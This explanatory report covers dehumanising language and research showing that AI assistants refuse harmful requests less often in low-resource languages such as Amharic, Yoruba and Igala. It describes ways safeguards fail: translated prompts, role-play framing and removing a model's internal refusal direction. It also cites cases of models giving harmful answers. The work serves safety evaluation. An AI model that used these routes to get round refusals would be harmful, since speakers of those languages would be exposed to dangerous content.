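# Dehumanising Language in AI Assistants Outside English: Weaker Refusals and Missing Measures

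## Dehumanisation, refusal training and floor scores

Dehumanising language describes or treats a group of people as less than fully human. Its best-known uses come from mass violence. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam points to ideologies that likened Jews in the Holocaust and Tutsis in Rwanda to vermin before the killing began. AI assistants, which are conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Claude built on large language models, can write such language in seconds and in dozens of languages, and their developers train them to refuse. In English, this training can work well enough that an assistant scores close to zero on a test of dehumanising output. But most people's first language is not English, and many other languages have little digital text for training models and few tools for detecting dehumanisation, so it is unclear how far the English score holds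 for their speakers.

### Two senses of being human

Haslam complained that most earlier writers on dehumanisation never defined the "humanness" that dehumanisers deny. He separated two senses of it. He called civility, refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher reasoning *uniquely human* traits because they distinguish people from other animals. *Human nature* covers traits that are typical of people or central to them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, whether or not other species share them. Haslam compares these traits to wings, which are a core feature of birds but don't reliably distinguish them from other creatures. Curiosity may be just as fundamental to humans without being unique to them.

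Haslam described a form of dehumanisation for each sense. Animalistic dehumanisation denies a group uniquely human traits and portrays its members as coarse, childish or driven by instinct, like animals. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them human nature and portrays them as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, like objects or automata. The distinction has some experimental support. In three studies, Haslam and his co-workers asked people to rate personality traits on both scales, and the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In a word-association task, participants linked artists more readily with animals than with automata, and businesspeople more readily with automata. Neither group is a usual target of prejudice, so on this account dehumanisation can occur in ordinary stereotypes, without hatred or conflict.

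A further distinction concerns how openly the denial happens. Explicit dehumanisation compares people directly with something non-human. Implicit dehumanisation withholds the human trait and names no animal or machine. Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, crossed this distinction with Haslam's two forms when they built a collection of English and German social-media posts for training detection software. That gives four cells, and here is a mild sentence for each, about an imaginary group of islanders:

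| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Animalistic** | "The islanders live like animals." | "The islanders are childish in the way they make decisions." |
| **Mechanistic** | "The islanders are robots." | "The islanders are cold people, and one is much like another." |

Some comparisons to animals or machines are praise, such as calling a man strong like a lion or an athlete a machine, as Assenmacher and colleagues note. Dehumanisation also comes in degrees. In *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, a review of the psychological research, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) write that a speaker can grant a group some human traits but fewer than others get. Any yes-or-no label on a sentence therefore depends on a decision about where to draw the line, which the label doesn't show.

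The psychologist Harriet Over raises a more basic objection. Researchers often measure dehumanisation by asking which human traits people attribute to a group, and their lists lean towards attractive traits. Jealousy, dishonesty and disloyalty are human too, but the lists tend to omit them. Perhaps people withhold the listed traits from groups they dislike because the traits are nice ones. Vaes and colleagues accept that this is a weakness of trait lists. In their partial replication, participants rated both how typical each trait was of a group and how human the trait was, and they still saw outsiders as less human, beyond what prejudice explained. That is a fair reply to the charge that dehumanisation is only dislike under another name, but it does not show that any particular list of words avoids the problem, and a detector built from such a list has the same weakness.

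### Polite denial and plain insult

Most content-moderation tools use the categories of toxicity and hate speech. Toxicity is, roughly, rude or abusive wording, whoever the target. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group. Definitions differ between platforms and datasets, but each category includes some language that isn't dehumanising and excludes some that is.

An insult does not necessarily dehumanise its target. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset that labels derogation and dehumanisation separately. Derogation covers content that attacks, demeans or insults a group. In the sample sentence, a speaker hates hearing the group's members talk because "they sound so silly". This does not deny anyone's humanity, or at most it comes close to the "childish" cell above. The dehumanisation label is reserved for content that treats people as less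 than human, often by calling them rats, insects or germs. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, and the language models that Saffari and colleagues tested often confused the two.

A text can also be civil and still dehumanise people. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, examined how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. The newspaper edits out abuse, and its descriptions became more humanising over the period. Yet "homosexual" had come to appear in much more dehumanising contexts than "gay", though the two words refer to much the same people. "Homosexual" is the older word and was a clinical term when medicine treated same-sex attraction as a disorder. Mendelsohn and colleagues also describe a 2012 survey in which respondents who read about "homosexual rights" showed less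 support than those who read about "gay and lesbian rights", though no moderator would delete either phrase. The difference came mainly from respondents with strong authoritarian leanings.

Standard toxicity and hate-speech classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) do badly on this sort of material. Assenmacher and colleagues point out that developers usually optimise these classifiers to find explicit abuse or profanity, so the classifiers tend to miss text that denies people's human qualities in inoffensive words.

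Researchers disagree on how broadly to define dehumanisation. Saffari and colleagues treat it as a particularly harmful form of hate speech. In Haslam's account, much of it involves no hate, and his examples include the complaint that modern medicine treats patients as passive bodies and neglects their individuality. A tester using the narrow definition would count comparisons to vermin as dehumanising, but not the sentence about the cold islanders. Assistants write politely by default, so the wider definition is more useful for judging their output.

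### Safety tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, some of it hateful. In safety tuning, which follows, developers train the model to imitate good answers, including refusals, to sample requests. They also have a person, or another model working from written rules, compare two answers to the same request, and then train the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. From these examples the model learns a general tendency to decline or redirect harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but only testing can show how far that tendency extends beyond the examples.

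A safe response need not be a flat refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within company policy. A model can do well on that measure by helping with the acceptable part of a request. A study may therefore report either refusal or harmlessness, which are different quantities.

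Studies that report refusal need separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones and be useless. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which compared 23 languages, gives another reason to separate them. A model's refusals of harmful prompts might change in a given language only because it follows instructions poorly in that language, and its behaviour on harmless prompts helps show whether this is the cause.

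### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers rank languages by how much digital text exists in them, because models learn languages from text. Companies rarely publish the mixture of languages in their training data, so Aziz and colleagues instead used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They classed languages above 1% as high-resource (English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese). Languages from 0.1% to 1% were medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian), and those below 0.1% were low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The study's 23 languages don't include Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers in southern India and Sri Lanka.

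*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) classifies languages differently, using an older scale that runs from class 0, the least resourced, to class 5. English is in class 5, Polish in 4, Thai and Belarusian in 3, Yoruba in 2, and Tajik and Bashkir in 1. Ivanova reasonably criticises the field for using "low-resourced" inconsistently. A footnote to the multilingual prompt set that she extended groups Polish with Thai and Yoruba as mid- and low-resource languages, but Polish is a high-resource language by the Common Crawl cut-offs. A finding about "low-resource languages" in one study may therefore concern languages that another study puts a tier higher.

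The ranking also has little to do with how many people are affected. By Ivanova's figures, Yoruba has about 47 million first-language speakers, more than Polish with 40 million. Tajik has more speakers than Belarusian (8.4 million compared with 5.1 million) but ranks two classes lower.

### Floor scores

A floor score is a test result so close to zero that it can't show real differences between models, groups or languages, just as a bathroom scale reads zero for both a letter and an empty envelope. The behaviour may be rare, the prompts may have been too easy to refuse, or the scoring may have missed failures, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Even if a few hundred answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be high enough to matter across millions of conversations.

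Developers regularly find that a safety test is too easy to distinguish between their models. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reported a test of 300 harmful requests about elections, run without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). Four of the five Claude models compared gave harmless responses every time, so the test could not rank those four, and the fifth did so 99.33% of the time. Anthropic then tried longer conversations in which simulated users escalated their demands step by step, and the same five models responded appropriately in 88% to 93% of cases. Their scores still overlap, given margins of error of four to six points, but all five models failed in some cases. With the earlier model Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had announced that it would stop reporting a benchmark on attacks against AI agents, because its models had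 scored at or near the maximum for several releases, "leaving little signal" to tell them apart. OpenAI had the same problem with its older safety tests and built harder ones around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

None of these tests concerned dehumanisation, but the same difficulty applies, because a tester who asks an assistant in English for crude comparisons of people to vermin is asking for exactly what its developers trained it to refuse.

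### Two assumptions behind an English score

An assistant that scores near zero for dehumanising text in English may also be used in Amharic and Tamil, which that score does not cover. The language of a test is easy to overlook once people start quoting the percentage. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025), for example, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate company policy, and adds that this abridged round of testing was in English only.

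A dehumanisation score near zero in English is reassuring about Amharic or Tamil only if two assumptions hold. First, the model must refuse the same requests about as often in that language as in English, and what it writes when it does not refuse must be no more dehumanising. Second, the scoring method, such as a word list, a trained classifier or a language model acting as judge, must catch the same share of dehumanising texts as it does in English and wrongly flag the same share of innocent ones.

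Each assumption needs its own evidence, first for the model's behaviour and then for the instrument. If the model refused less often in Amharic but the instrument worked, the Amharic score would rise and reveal the problem. If the model behaved the same in both languages but the instrument flagged harmless Amharic sentences, the result would be a false alarm. The bad case is when the model writes more dehumanising text in Amharic and the instrument cannot recognise it. The Amharic score would then be near zero, like the English score, and the agreement between them would seem to confirm both assumptions.

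Answers that are harmless only by accident, because the model misunderstood the request or could not write usable text in the language, are a problem for both assumptions. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a judge that gave such answers the same "non-harmful" label as genuine refusals. An audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, all from fairly small models, classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as deflections over language or failures to produce a proper answer. Safety tuning did not cause this second group, which may disappear once a later model learns the language better.

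## How refusal rates change with language

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach, and separately Deng and colleagues, reported that models were less safe in languages with little digital text. Later researchers have mostly found the same, but the drop they measured ranges from none to more than eighty percentage points. Part of that range reflects real differences between models, and the rest comes from how testers wrote the prompts and scored the answers.

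### Three small models in 23 languages

In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues published refusal rates for three models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. All three models are small, and the study ran on a single graphics card.

The requests came from PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful requests from three older English safety tests and everyday harmless ones. Its makers had translated the English originals with Google Translate, and Aziz and colleagues did the same to add nine languages. Each language therefore has the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so a lower refusal rate in Khmer can't be due to a different choice of questions, though it could be due to bad translation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled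 each answer as a refusal or not. It was instructed to count an answer as a non-refusal if it gave any substantial part of what the user wanted, even with warnings.

The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, with harmful requests first and harmless ones second.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
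| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

The refusal rate for harmful requests falls by nine points between the high and medium tiers and by another 35 between medium and low. A tester who stopped at Hindi or Arabic would miss most of the drop. Rates in some languages are also well below their tier's average. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and Llama 9.8%, against 89.5% and 92.7% in English. Gemma still refused 72.7% in Amharic, and its lowest rate was 54.9%, in Burmese. Gemma is only slightly larger than the other two, so size alone is unlikely to explain why its refusal rate dropped so much less.

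In low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones on average. That gap of about 34 points compares with about 87 in high-resource languages. The models still told the two kinds of request apart to some extent, so their refusals had not merely become erratic. Aziz and colleagues also found traces of the distinction in the models' internal activations, even where refusal failed.

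In some languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests nearly vanished. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so its refusals had little to do with harm, and the high rate doesn't show that it was safer in that language. In Amharic, it refused 5.4% of harmless requests and 4.4% of harmful ones. The judge was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so a low refusal rate for harmless requests doesn't prove that a model answered them well, and a model did not necessarily fulfil the harmful requests it didn't refuse.

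### How far the judge and the translations can be trusted

Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of the judge's labels, 100 in each low-resource language. The annotators, who worked partly from machine translations of the answers, agreed with the judge on 92.5% of the labels. Agreement ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had labelled the answer a refusal and the annotator had not. The published refusal rates for low-resource languages are therefore probably a little too high, which would make the real drop somewhat larger than the published one.

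The audit covered only answers in low-resource languages, but there are signs that the scoring is unreliable in other languages too. Llama's refusal rate was 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 50.5% in Korean, far below its rates in Greek or Hebrew. When Aziz and colleagues rescored the answers with PolyGuard, a guard model (a model built to screen text for harmful content), both rates rose to about 95%. A second guard model, Qwen3Guard, raised the original rates by only seven or eight points. At least one of these judges is badly wrong about these answers, and the only way to tell which is to read them.

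The result for low-resource languages is more robust. Qwen3Guard could score four of the six languages (Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala). Across those four, using it changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful prompts by less than four points, though rates in single languages moved by up to twelve. PolyGuard covers none of the six.

Translation is harder to rule out as a cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals, and similarity stayed above 88 out of 100 in every language. This check can detect lost meaning but not unnatural phrasing. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked 500 prompts in each of two languages and found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones when a language model had translated them without further revision. These rates don't transfer to PolyRefuse, because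 the reviewers looked for cultural fit as well as accuracy and Google Translate may do better or worse. They are still high enough to be a reason for caution about a purely machine-translated test.

Aziz and colleagues also tested the models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The models refused even less often: 6.0% of the time for Qwen, 14.9% for Gemma and 16.2% for Llama. Low refusal therefore isn't limited to text from Google Translate. It is unclear how much of it is due to language, because Aziz and colleagues didn't run an English version of the prompts. Many of the prompts concern privacy, misleading information or local sensitivities and are less blunt than a request for a weapon, so the models might have answered many of them in English too.

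### Bengali and Malay on larger models

Ning and colleagues tested larger models on their own benchmark, including the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The benchmark has about 45,000 items in twelve languages, of which only Bengali and Malay count as low-resource. Some items are translations adapted to local culture, and others come from web pages and forums in the language.

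The published "vulnerability score", where higher is worse, combines two measures and is not a refusal rate. Half of it comes from a quiz in which the model reads several prompts and picks out the unsafe ones. The other half comes from the model's responses to prompts, with heavier penalties when the prompt is more dangerous.

Eight of the nine models scored worse in Bengali than in English, and six scored worse in Malay. GPT-4o's score rose from 15.6 in English to 24.5 in Bengali and 19.9 in Malay, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 14.0 to 24.0 in Bengali and 26.6 in Malay. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a worse English score, 28.7, and its score changed little in Bengali (31.3) and Malay (30.4). So far, these results agree with those of Aziz and colleagues, though the differences are smaller.

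But the resource ranking predicts the other results poorly. Both GPT-4o and Claude did worst in Hungarian, a medium-resource language. Claude scored far better in Thai (5.9) and Arabic (7.0) than in English, but it was also unusually likely to treat innocent prompts as unsafe in those two languages. Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusals fell sharply in Amharic, scored better in Bengali and Malay than in English.

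These scores are a limited measure of refusal for two reasons. Ning and colleagues report that models gave relatively few unsafe responses and did worse on the quiz, so a model with a poor score may still refuse most harmful requests from users. The questions collected in one language also have no exact counterparts in another, so some of the difference between the Hungarian and Thai scores may come from the questions themselves.

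### Kazakh and Russian

Kazakhstan makes a good natural test because many people there use both Kazakh and Russian, often in the same sentence. In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models in the two languages, classing Kazakh as low-resource and Russian as high-resource. Native speakers translated the questions by hand and adapted them, for example by changing Daisy and John to Aizhan and Nurlan. They also wrote new questions about Kazakhstan and Russia, on subjects such as politics and disputed history. The measure was the share of safe answers, which included both refusals and harmless general information.

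Eight of the eleven models tested in both languages were safer in Kazakh than in Russian, the opposite of what the other studies would suggest. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 95.8% of Kazakh questions and 87.6% of Russian ones, and Claude to 96.5% and 93.5%. Goloburda and colleagues saw far fewer outright refusals in Kazakh, so they suspect that the models often failed to understand the Kazakh questions and answered with bland generalities.

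Another possible explanation is that the Russian and Kazakh question sets differ. The Russian set contains 597 questions about Russia that have no Kazakh version, and for almost every model whose errors the study breaks down, most of the unsafe Russian answers were to questions on regional subjects. Leaving out all the regional questions gives a fairer comparison, on 2,724 questions that exist in both languages. The table shows the total number of unsafe answers that Goloburda and colleagues counted in the remaining categories.

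| Model | Unsafe answers in Russian | Unsafe answers in Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 47 |
| YandexGPT | 200 | 245 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97 | 207 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 186 | 182 |

On these questions, only GPT-4o was clearly safer in Kazakh than in Russian. Claude and the larger Llama model gave about twice as many unsafe answers in Kazakh as in Russian, and most of the increase came from prompts about discrimination and hateful language. The smaller Llama model gave almost the same number in both languages. None of these models showed a collapse like the one Aziz and colleagues found in Amharic, but a high safe-answer rate is easier to achieve than a high refusal rate, because a model can give a safe answer without recognising any danger.

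Small differences in this table deserve little weight. GPT-4o judged the answers using a list of yes-or-no questions for each type of risk, and it matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of roughly 1,000 answers in each language. Claude's 38 and 18 unsafe answers are 1.4% and 0.7% of the total, a difference too small to establish with a judge that is wrong one time in ten. GPT-4o also judged its own answers, which might help explain its good results.

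A second comparison used 500 direct requests with the same meaning in Kazakh, in Russian and in a natural mixture of the two. Claude gave 9 unsafe answers in Kazakh and 22 in Russian, and GPT-4o gave 8 and 27. Llama-3.1-70B was less safe in Kazakh, with 50 unsafe answers against 34 in Russian, and did worst on the mixture, with 86. YandexGPT, a Russian commercial model, was also less safe in Kazakh (65 against 42) but gave its fewest unsafe answers on the mixture (36). The larger Llama model was less safe in Kazakh in both comparisons, but Claude's result reversed, possibly because the 500 requests were drawn at random from all the direct requests and so could include questions about Kazakhstan.

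### Four West African languages

Faruna (2026) reports a much larger gap in a commercial model in *LSR*. The benchmark covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English prompts, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

The test has serious faults, which make these figures less alarming than they look. It used only 14 prompts per language. Five refusals out of 14, roughly the Igala result, would be consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from 16% to 61% (95% confidence interval). The gap between English and Igala is too wide to be explained by chance, but the order of the four African languages could easily be due to chance. So could the finding that refusals dropped equally for all four types of harm, since each type had only a handful of prompts.

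The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. The English prompts ask bluntly how to kill someone or prepare a poison, while those in the African languages place the request in a local setting, such as a role-play with a royal figure, a historical drama or a record of folklore. Faruna sensibly wanted prompts that a native speaker might write, which avoids the stiffness of machine translation. But disguising a request as fiction can weaken refusal in English too, as Faruna acknowledges. The test would need the same disguised requests in English, or blunt ones in Yoruba, to separate the two effects. Without either, Faruna's conclusion that language was the main cause is a guess.

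The scoring is also biased towards finding a gap. A program searched the answers for English phrases such as "I cannot" and "apologize", and treated any answer shorter than 20 words as a probable refusal, so a longer refusal written in Hausa would count as compliance. Faruna's summary statistic also contains an error. The formula divides the refusal rate in each language by the English rate and subtracts the result from one, which gives a loss of about 0.61 for Igala. The published value of 0.55 is instead the English rate of 90% minus the Igala rate of 35%.

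Faruna describes four harmful answers, one in each African language, including an explanation in Igala of how to prepare a potentially lethal substance. These answers show that Gemini 2.5 Flash could fail in these languages and that the failures were not all products of the keyword search. But the percentages are too unreliable to show how often it failed, or how much more often than in English.

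### Current commercial models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time without a system prompt and 98.54% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. It refused 0.09% and 0.47%, respectively, of sensitive but legitimate requests in the same languages, so the high harmless rate was not the result of indiscriminate refusal.

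Anthropic pools the seven languages into one figure, so the rates for individual languages could differ a fair amount. If each language had the same number of prompts, the Hindi rate would be about 74% if every failure happened in Hindi, and all seven rates would be near 96% if the failures were spread evenly. No language in the set could then have fallen to Amharic levels. A more serious limitation is that none of the seven is low-resource by the cut-offs that Aziz and colleagues use.

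Results from the small open models show how much such a selection of languages can miss. Aziz and colleagues measured refusal rates for harmful requests that average 81.2% for Qwen, 93.4% for Gemma and 78.5% for Llama over the same seven languages. In the low-resource languages, the rates were 28.8%, 70.3% and 32.5%. Gemma's 93.4% would look respectable in a system card, but readers could not tell from it that the model refused barely half of harmful requests in Burmese.

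Claude Opus 5 may not have a similar drop. It is far more capable than any of those three models, Anthropic's safety tuning is different, and it may handle Burmese well. Its pooled rate can't show whether the low-resource gap has persisted, narrowed or disappeared. A good result for Claude also wouldn't show that OpenAI's or Google's current models do well, since Gemma and Qwen, which are similar in size and were given identical prompts, ended up more than forty points apart in low-resource languages.

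The language-by-language evidence here on commercial models is mixed and comes from older models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored worse in Bengali and Malay than in English, on a measure that only partly reflects refusal. GPT-4o did at least as well in Kazakh as in Russian. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced some plainly harmful answers in West African languages, but nobody has properly measured how often. It is reasonable to suspect that some gap remains in the newest models, particularly in languages with less text than Bengali or Kazakh, but these results are not enough to estimate its size.

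## Why refusal training carries over incompletely

Developers do most of their safety tuning in English and a few other widely written languages. When a model refuses a harmful request in Khmer, it relies largely on what it learned from those languages, and in many languages the training carries over only part of the time. To find out why, several research groups have examined the numbers a model computes between reading a request and starting its answer.

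### Measuring harm inside a model

A model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A few dozen layers revise these numbers one after another. The model uses the final numbers to predict the first token of its answer, and if that token is "Sorry", a refusal usually follows.

Aziz and colleagues recorded the activations at the final token of each request, at one layer of the model. Call the average over harmful requests H and the average over harmless requests N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between them, scaled to a length of one:

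v = (H − N) / ‖H − N‖

A new request x has activations h(x). Its harmfulness score is the projection of those activations on the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, with H = (5, 5) and N = (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the average harmless one scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

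Any two sets of texts produce different average activations, so this direction might have nothing to do with refusal. To test this, Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from their ten high-resource languages and altered the models' activations along it. Removing that component made all three models stop refusing most harmful requests, and increasing it made them refuse more often in many low-resource languages. The direction is therefore part of what causes refusal in these models, as Arditi and colleagues found for English in 2024.

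The direction may not measure harm alone. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model can seem ready to accept a harmful instruction at the instruction's last token and still refuse a few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's message. Recognising harm and refusing may therefore be separate steps, and a difference between harmful and harmless requests can reflect both. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a very similar construction a refusal direction.

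### Weak recognition or a weak signal

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, perhaps because it processes Amharic poorly. Or its activations may register the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. The answer can look the same in both cases, but the fixes would differ. A model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones has to learn more of the language, while a weak signal might only need adjusting.

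Wang and colleagues favoured the explanation that models recognise harmful requests less well in languages other than English. They measured how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless requests separated into two clusters, using the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. Harmful requests that the model did not refuse lay between the two clusters.

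That fits the explanation, but the Yoruba result does not. Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, although Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba clusters are compact but poorly separated, which inflates the score. They may be right, but then the score is a poor guide to what a model can detect.

Aziz and colleagues ran a more direct test. They used the direction learned from high-resource languages to score requests in the other languages, then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Most languages came out above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. The AUC was high even in some languages in which the model rarely refused. It is calculated from the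 labels that came with the requests, so mistakes in judging the models' answers can't affect it.

However, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

The two-number example shows how much a shift in scores can reduce refusals of harmful requests. Suppose that English scores form bell curves around averages of 7 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1.25, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 4.5, the midpoint. (Real models have no such sharp cut-off, but they refuse more as the score rises.) In an imaginary low-resource language, the spread is the same, but the averages fall to 3.5 and 1.

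| Language and threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English, 4.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Low-resource language, 4.5 | 21.2% | 0.3% |
| Low-resource language, 2.25 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

In the low-resource language, a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one 92% of the time, but the model refuses only about a fifth of the harmful ones. Moving the threshold to the new midpoint between the average harmful and harmless scores recovers most of the lost refusals. It doesn't restore the English result, because the two averages are closer together than in English and more harmless requests score above the threshold.

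A pure downward shift should also reduce refusals of harmless requests, but Aziz and colleagues found that real models refuse more harmless requests in low-resource languages. There must be another cause, and the obvious candidate is that the models misunderstand some requests.

Translation might explain some of the shift. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, used Google Translate to put English safety data into Hausa and found that it softened harmful language, which human editors then had to restore. Aziz and colleagues used the same tool without such editing. If it softened their requests too, lower scores would be correct because the translated requests were less harmful.

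### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) came to a much bleaker conclusion. To build a collection called LoDNA, they translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline, into Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana. Native speakers corrected each translation and then wrote a second version in more natural local phrasing.

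Oppong and colleagues' main measure, the retained component, is the share of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests that remains in the other language, measured along the English direction. In the worked example, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, so the retained component would be 50%. With the literal translations, it was below 10% in eleven of twelve combinations of model and language. Six of the twelve values were negative, meaning that harmful questions scored lower on average than harmless texts. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

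Differences in models and languages can't explain why these results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, because both groups tested Amharic and Swahili in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Oppong and colleagues report a negative value in three of the four combinations of language and model, which is very hard to reconcile with an AUC well above 0.5.

The harmless texts are the most likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues used a set of safe prompts for English, general instructions for Hausa and Swahili, and sentences from an English–Twi translation corpus for Twi. When they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, the result also included differences between those collections, such as subject, length and style. The English and Twi directions could therefore differ even in a model that detected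 harm equally well in both languages.

The same subtraction also undermines their finding that literal and localised questions produced almost identical directions. The questions are close paraphrases, and the same harmless average is subtracted from both sets, so similar directions are unsurprising.

The groups also looked at different layers. Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements halfway through Llama, while Aziz and colleagues chose an earlier layer, where the direction affected refusal most. The choice of layer could matter a good deal. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of eight languages, found that signals related to harm were concentrated in the late layers of three models but organised differently in each.

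Besides studying activations, Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average was about 1%. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently, probably many of them. For Swahili, the average over their models was about 0.2%, whereas Aziz and colleagues had seen Qwen refuse 23% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama 39%. The two sets of questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

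When asked in English whether American Indians are genetically less capable, Llama called the idea a misconception and a stereotype. Its short reply to a literal Hausa translation of the question seemed to endorse the stereotype. One answer can't show how often this happens, but an English test would never reveal this kind of failure.

Other answers show how hard it is to tell whether a model understood the request. Mistral, the third model, offered in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. Oppong and colleagues cite this as a case where the model clearly understood but failed to refuse, yet their note beside the example describes its understanding as limited. Native speakers also found Qwen's Amharic badly corrupted, with broken script and switches into Chinese. At least some failures in these languages are failures to understand or to write.

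Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence on whether the models detect harm, because their requests match across languages and they tested cause and effect. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their own evidence is only correlational. Rerunning LoDNA with one set of harmless requests, translated into all five languages, would do much to resolve the question.

### Whether one direction serves every language

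Wang and colleagues found that the English refusal direction controlled refusal in thirteen other languages, and that directions learned from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. They limited this claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. The exception was Yoruba, where strengthening the English direction in Gemma cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 58% to 28%. In most other languages, the share fell to zero.

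To see whether Yoruba was a special case, Ivanova repeated the work with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. She used one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered before and after she strengthened the English direction.

| Language | Unmodified model | English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
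| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The English direction therefore has a large effect even in languages where the model almost never refuses. The direction learned from Belarusian worked nearly as well as the English one, but removing the Bashkir direction barely changed refusals in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from the languages where the model is least safe don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

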